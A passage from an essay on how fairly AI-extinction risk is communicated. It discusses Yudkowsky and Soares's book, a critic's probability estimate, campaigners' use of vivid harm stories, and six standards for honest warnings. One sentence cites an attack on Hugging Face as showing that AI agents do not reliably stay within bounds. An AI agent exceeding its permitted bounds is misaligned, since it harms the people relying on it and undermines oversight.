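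*Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument, not a string of gloomy stories. The argument is that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point, but present methods give people very little say over what such an AI would steer towards. It could steer in many directions, most of which aren't good.

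The last step is the weakest as it stands. Most ways of arranging bricks don't make a house, but builders still build houses because they don't arrange bricks at random. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that builders know how to lay bricks, while nobody knows how to give a modern AI a chosen aim. The dispute is therefore about how well training works. One critic, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, thinks it will probably work well enough. He estimates a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the five stages he thinks would lead to it.

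*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a defence of the book, objects to multiplying the blogger's five estimates, because almost anything can look improbable if it is divided into enough stages. For example, if humanity had a 97 per cent chance of surviving each year, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving a century. This is a fair warning about the method, but it doesn't show that any of the five estimates is too low. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better, though limited, evidence against him, because it shows that training doesn't reliably keep AI agents within bounds.

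The same defence describes the book as a short introduction for the general public, and concedes that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making a mistake. Their certainty comes from years of looking for a solution and not finding one. A commenter pointed out that many other researchers know of no solution either and are far less certain. He wanted the introduction to warn readers that such a short book couldn't give its authors' full reasons for being almost sure.

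Such a warning would have been fairer. The defence is that dwelling on Yudkowsky and Soares's overconfidence is an ad hominem attack. That is right about their argument, which readers can judge for themselves. But the title expresses near certainty, and readers have to rely on the two men's judgement for that. This isn't manipulation by Noggle's standard, since Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe what they say. They also don't seem careless in Klenk's sense, because they have published long answers to objections online.

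Advocates' sincerity is hard to separate from their publicity strategy. Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes a split between people who favour a moderate message and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a blunt one. Both sides believe what they say, and both also think their own message is better publicity. The institute thinks the public is tired of focus-grouped messages.

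### Talking about jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues used focus groups, and after extinction came last in their message test, they advised campaigners to begin with harms closer to people's daily lives. Their surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries had found 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. They also found that Google search interest in AI regulation stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

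They explain that response with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They say Raine's case leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend telling vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a political issue.

This advice is more open to the charge of manipulation than the argument it replaces. Nanda gives listeners a probability and tells them they are right to doubt it. A campaigner who tells Raine's story so that parents will overestimate the danger is trying to give them a belief that he thinks is false. That is manipulation even by the speaker's standard, though sincere warnings about extinction are not. The advice also treats probability as irrelevant, which is what critics accuse the doomers of doing.

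Trippenbach and colleagues can be read more charitably. They say that such stories make the issue more important to people, and they don't say that they want parents to get the numbers wrong. One child's death can be reason enough to examine a product, as one crash is for an aircraft. If a speaker tells the story and adds that nobody knows how many such cases there are, and parents still want safer chatbots, they haven't been misled.

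The nearer harms are also real, and the audience has its own reasons to care about them. Extinction may seem remote to a father who knows exactly what it would mean to lose his daughter or his job. Campaigners who talk to him about those losses are taking his concerns seriously, and they may share them. Politicians routinely build coalitions this way, with supporters who back the same bill for different reasons.

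The difficulty comes when the campaigner has a further purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that these measures will later help prevent catastrophe. They say so in public, but a parent who signs a petition is unlikely to have read their paper. One way to judge such a petition is to ask whether its measure would be worth having for the children's sake alone. Safety testing of chatbots probably would be. A limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI would do little for a lonely teenager, and a campaigner who presented it to parents as child protection would be using a reasonable fear to win support for a measure that doesn't address it.

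The strategy may also fail to achieve its aim, for the reason MacAskill gave. People who join a campaign because of chatbots may leave once chatbots have age limits. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this danger, as well as the danger that the industry's allies will dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. Exaggerated stories would make that easier.

### Standards for a fair warning

Whichever case advocates make, some ways of making it are fairer than others. Accounts of manipulation and experiments on how people handle small probabilities suggest six standards of fairness. These are inferences, and the work behind them was not designed to test them as rules for warnings about AI.

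1. **Say whose estimate it is, and give the range.** "Experts say" hides both the person and the disagreement. Hubinger's "I personally think" is better, and better still with a lower and a higher figure from other people.

2. **Give the chance as a percentage and as odds.** Survey answers about extinction changed enormously when researchers switched to odds and added examples. A speaker who uses both formats gives up the chance to pick the more alarming one, or the more soothing.

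3. **Keep the baseline and marginal probabilities apart.** The audience should hear both, and if nobody knows the marginal one, the speaker should admit it.

4. **Say what evidence would lower the estimate.** This lets listeners check the forecast as events unfold, and a speaker who can think of nothing has told them something too.

5. **State the main objection** in words that the people who hold it would accept.

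6. **Say who paid**, in the message itself. Nanda disclosed at the top of his post that he had recently joined Anthropic. The working-paper version of the government calculation, Shulman and Thornley (2024), identifies Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk.

Here is an invented warning of a familiar kind:

> Experts say there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill you and everyone you love within ten years. Sign our petition now and help stop it.

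Rewritten to meet the standards, with an invented sponsor, it might read:

> I think there is about a 10 per cent chance (1 in 10) that AI will kill everyone within ten years. This is my own judgement, because nobody can calculate the figure. Other people's estimates run from under 0.01 per cent (1 in 10,000) to near certainty, and a group of forecasters with good records put it at 0.38 per cent (about 1 in 260) by 2100. Many scientists think we will keep control of AI because we decide how to train it. If researchers learned to tell reliably when an AI was hiding its aims, I would lower my figure a lot. Our petition asks governments to ban superintelligence. A ban would remove much of the danger if every country kept to it, but I don't know whether they would. Your signature would only slightly raise the chance of a ban. The Larch Fund, which campaigns for a ban, paid for this message.

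The new version is about five times as long and takes a minute to read aloud. Many people will scroll past before the second sentence, and those who stay may choose whichever estimate lets them stop worrying. The admission about the signature probably weakens the appeal most, because frightening messages tend to work best when people believe they can act effectively against the danger.

A campaigner with only 15 seconds could keep the first sentence, the range and the sponsor's name, and put the rest on a web page. Few viewers will visit the page, but those who doubt the figure will know where to look. Viewers who already distrust warnings about AI might prefer the long version, since it answers their questions.

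A petition organizer could test each version of the warning on a different group. He should count signatures and also ask people how likely they now think the disaster is, whose estimate they heard and what they expect the petition to achieve. If the short warning wins more signatures but leaves people believing that scientists have measured the danger, he will have to decide whether the extra signatures justify leaving people with that false belief.
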